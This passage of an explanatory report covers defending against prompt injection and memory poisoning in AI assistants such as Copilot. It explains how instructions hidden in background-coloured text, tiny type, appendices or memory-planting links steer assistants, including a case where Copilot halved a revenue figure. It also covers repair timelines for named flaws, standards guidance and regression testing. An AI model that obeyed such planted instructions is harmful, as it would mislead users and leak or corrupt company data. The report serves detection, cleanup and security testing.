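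A company with thousands of employees needs a way to search the memories its AI assistant has stored. Microsoft records changes to Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory in the customer's audit logs, and lets administrators search for stored entries and remove them. Varonis found no comparable log entry when it planted memories in Copilot Personal, so an investigator looking into that product depends on the user's own list of memories.

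Investigators can also look for the links that plant memories. Microsoft (2026), in an article on businesses that plant recommendations, provides search queries that find links to AI assistants when the prompt in the link contains words such as "remember" or "trusted". One query identifies the employees who clicked. The queries cover at most the previous 30 days, so in October they would miss a link clicked in July. They also miss prompts that avoid the listed words.

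A search written by Alonso (2026), a contributor to a public collection of security queries, looks for the same suspicious phrase in several separate conversations with one agent. The search could find a planted memory however it got in, but only if the agent repeats a phrase on the search's list.

Deleting a saved memory may not end the planted text's influence. If Copilot also personalises its answers from chat history, the conversation in which it read the text could still affect them. Microsoft describes a hypothetical attack in which a shared document does nothing when the user opens it, but a message days later triggers the instruction hidden in it. An investigator should therefore remove the source document and the affected conversations as well as the memory.

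A vendor can recheck memories each time the assistant uses them, a practice Microsoft lists among its design principles. An improved filter could then catch an entry that an older version let through.

### Cleaning up infected documents

Deleting the file that started an attack like the one on Copilot for Word does not remove the copies, and Måløy explains that each copy can infect other documents without the original.

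The number of infected documents depends on how long the flaw stays open. If each one serves as a source for one new document a month, the number doubles every month, and one file becomes 16 after four months. Real reuse rates will vary widely, since most reports are never reused and a template may be reused every day.

A company could search its files for text in the same colour as the background or in unusually small type. It should also search the plain text that the model receives, because an attacker can hide an instruction in other ways, such as placing it in the middle of a long appendix. When the search finds an infected file, the company can trace which documents people drafted from it and restore each one from a version saved before the infection. Removing the hidden text would not correct a revenue figure that Copilot had already halved, so somebody also has to compare the numbers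 with the accounts.

There is little evidence that any of this works. iTnews reports that a memory planted through one of Måløy's earlier attacks persisted until someone deleted it by hand, which suggests that deletion works once the user has found the entry. Nobody appears to have published data on how many planted memories or infected documents a search finds. A company could measure this by planting harmless markers in test accounts and asking its investigators to find them. If they found all 60 markers, the rule of three would put the share of markers of that kind that they miss below about 5%.

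### Months to fix, weeks to release

Published timelines for the flaws in this account range from about seven weeks to more than eight months.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 7 weeks |
| Copilot Cowork's sandbox | 24 June 2026 | By 19 August 2026 | At most 8 weeks |
| ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 81 days |
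| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | About 4 months |
| Reprompt | August 2025 | January 2026 | About 5 months |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |
| Copilot in Word | 6 March 2026 | Still open on 28 July 2026 | More than 144 days |

New models come out much faster. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently. At that pace, a company would release about 20 models in the eight months that CoSnitch stayed open.

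This comparison suggests only that a flaw can easily outlast the model researchers found it in, so a vendor may be preparing a fix for one model while its product moves to another. The Word case is better evidence of this than Google's releases, because it concerns a single product, and Måløy's July test already used a newer model than the one Microsoft had introduced as a fix the day before.

The first figure measures how often releases come out, and the second measures how long one repair takes from start to finish, so the comparison does not show that Google develops models faster than Microsoft repairs flaws. A vendor that takes eight months over every repair could complete 200 a year by working on about 130 at once. Each Gemini model also took far longer to develop than the gap between releases.

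A long interval also does not prove neglect. The 144 days for Word run from report to publication and include two extensions and two attempted fixes. The first fix took only 28 days, and Måløy bypassed it within a week. A vendor judged on speed alone would have an incentive to release more fixes like that one. Researchers also chose which cases to publish, so these may be harder or more serious than the average report.

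### What official guidance asks for

Several standards bodies treat security testing as a recurring task. ETSI's TS 104 223 tells developers to treat a major update as a new version of the model and retest its security. It also tells operators to keep logs that can support an investigation. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 and also voluntary, asks organisations to monitor deployed systems, manage changes and be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

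NIST's work on agents is newer. CAISI concluded from its hijacking experiments that evaluations must keep adapting. In January 2026, it asked companies and researchers how to secure agents and measure their security.

OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications recommended regular attack simulations that treat the model as an untrusted user. Testers should assume that the model may output anything and check whether its permissions still restrict what it can do. Prompt injection remained first in the 2026 edition. OWASP has a separate list for agents, which includes an entry for poisoned memory and context, so a company that tests only single conversations against the first list would miss much of the second.

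Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, propose a more detailed process with six phases: specification, design, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. A team must produce evidence at each phase before continuing, and more evidence when failure would do more harm. The researchers say they have not yet validated the process in practice.

### The cost of testing and the danger of familiar tests

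Investigating a test's results often takes more work than running the test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vendor replays each of 500 old exploits 20 times at five cents a run. The 10,000 runs cost $500. An adaptive search on the scale of Google's swarm study, with up to 320 queries in each of 100 scenarios, would add up to $1,600 for the target model, plus the cost of running the attacking models. If 1% of the replays raise an alarm and an engineer spends 20 minutes on each, the investigation takes about 33 hours. A vendor with weekly releases would need almost a full-time employee for this work alone.

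Unlike a garden centre, a vendor can spread this cost over all its customers. It makes sense for the vendor to run the regression tests on every change and save the adaptive search for changes to the model, tools or permissions. The customer can concentrate on what the vendor cannot see, such as its own connectors and settings.

The amount of testing should also depend on the possible harm. Syed and colleagues place scheduling assistants in a moderate risk tier and agents that manage financial accounts in a high one. They warn against reusing safeguards from low-risk uses in dangerous ones. An office assistant changes tier when it gains a payment tool, even if its model and filters stay the same.

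Repeatedly testing a system against the same attacks can make it look safer than it is, because developers keep the adjustments that improve the score, including those that improved it by luck. Suppose a vendor tries 20 versions of a filter on the same 300 attacks, and every version has a true miss rate of 5%. A version would let through 15 attacks on average, but the best of the 20 will typically let through only eight or nine. The vendor would pick that version and report a miss rate of about 2.8%, although it is no better than the others.

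Regression tests are useful for catching old faults, but a perfect score on them does not estimate the risk from new attacks. This is especially true if the model was trained on the test attacks, because it may have learned to recognise those particular texts. To estimate the risk from new attacks, the vendor needs attacks that the developers have not seen, and should use them only for the final check before a release. Afterwards the vendor can add those attacks to the regression tests, and somebody has to write new ones. Scores from different sets of attacks are hard to compare, so the vendor should also run the previous version of the product against the new set.
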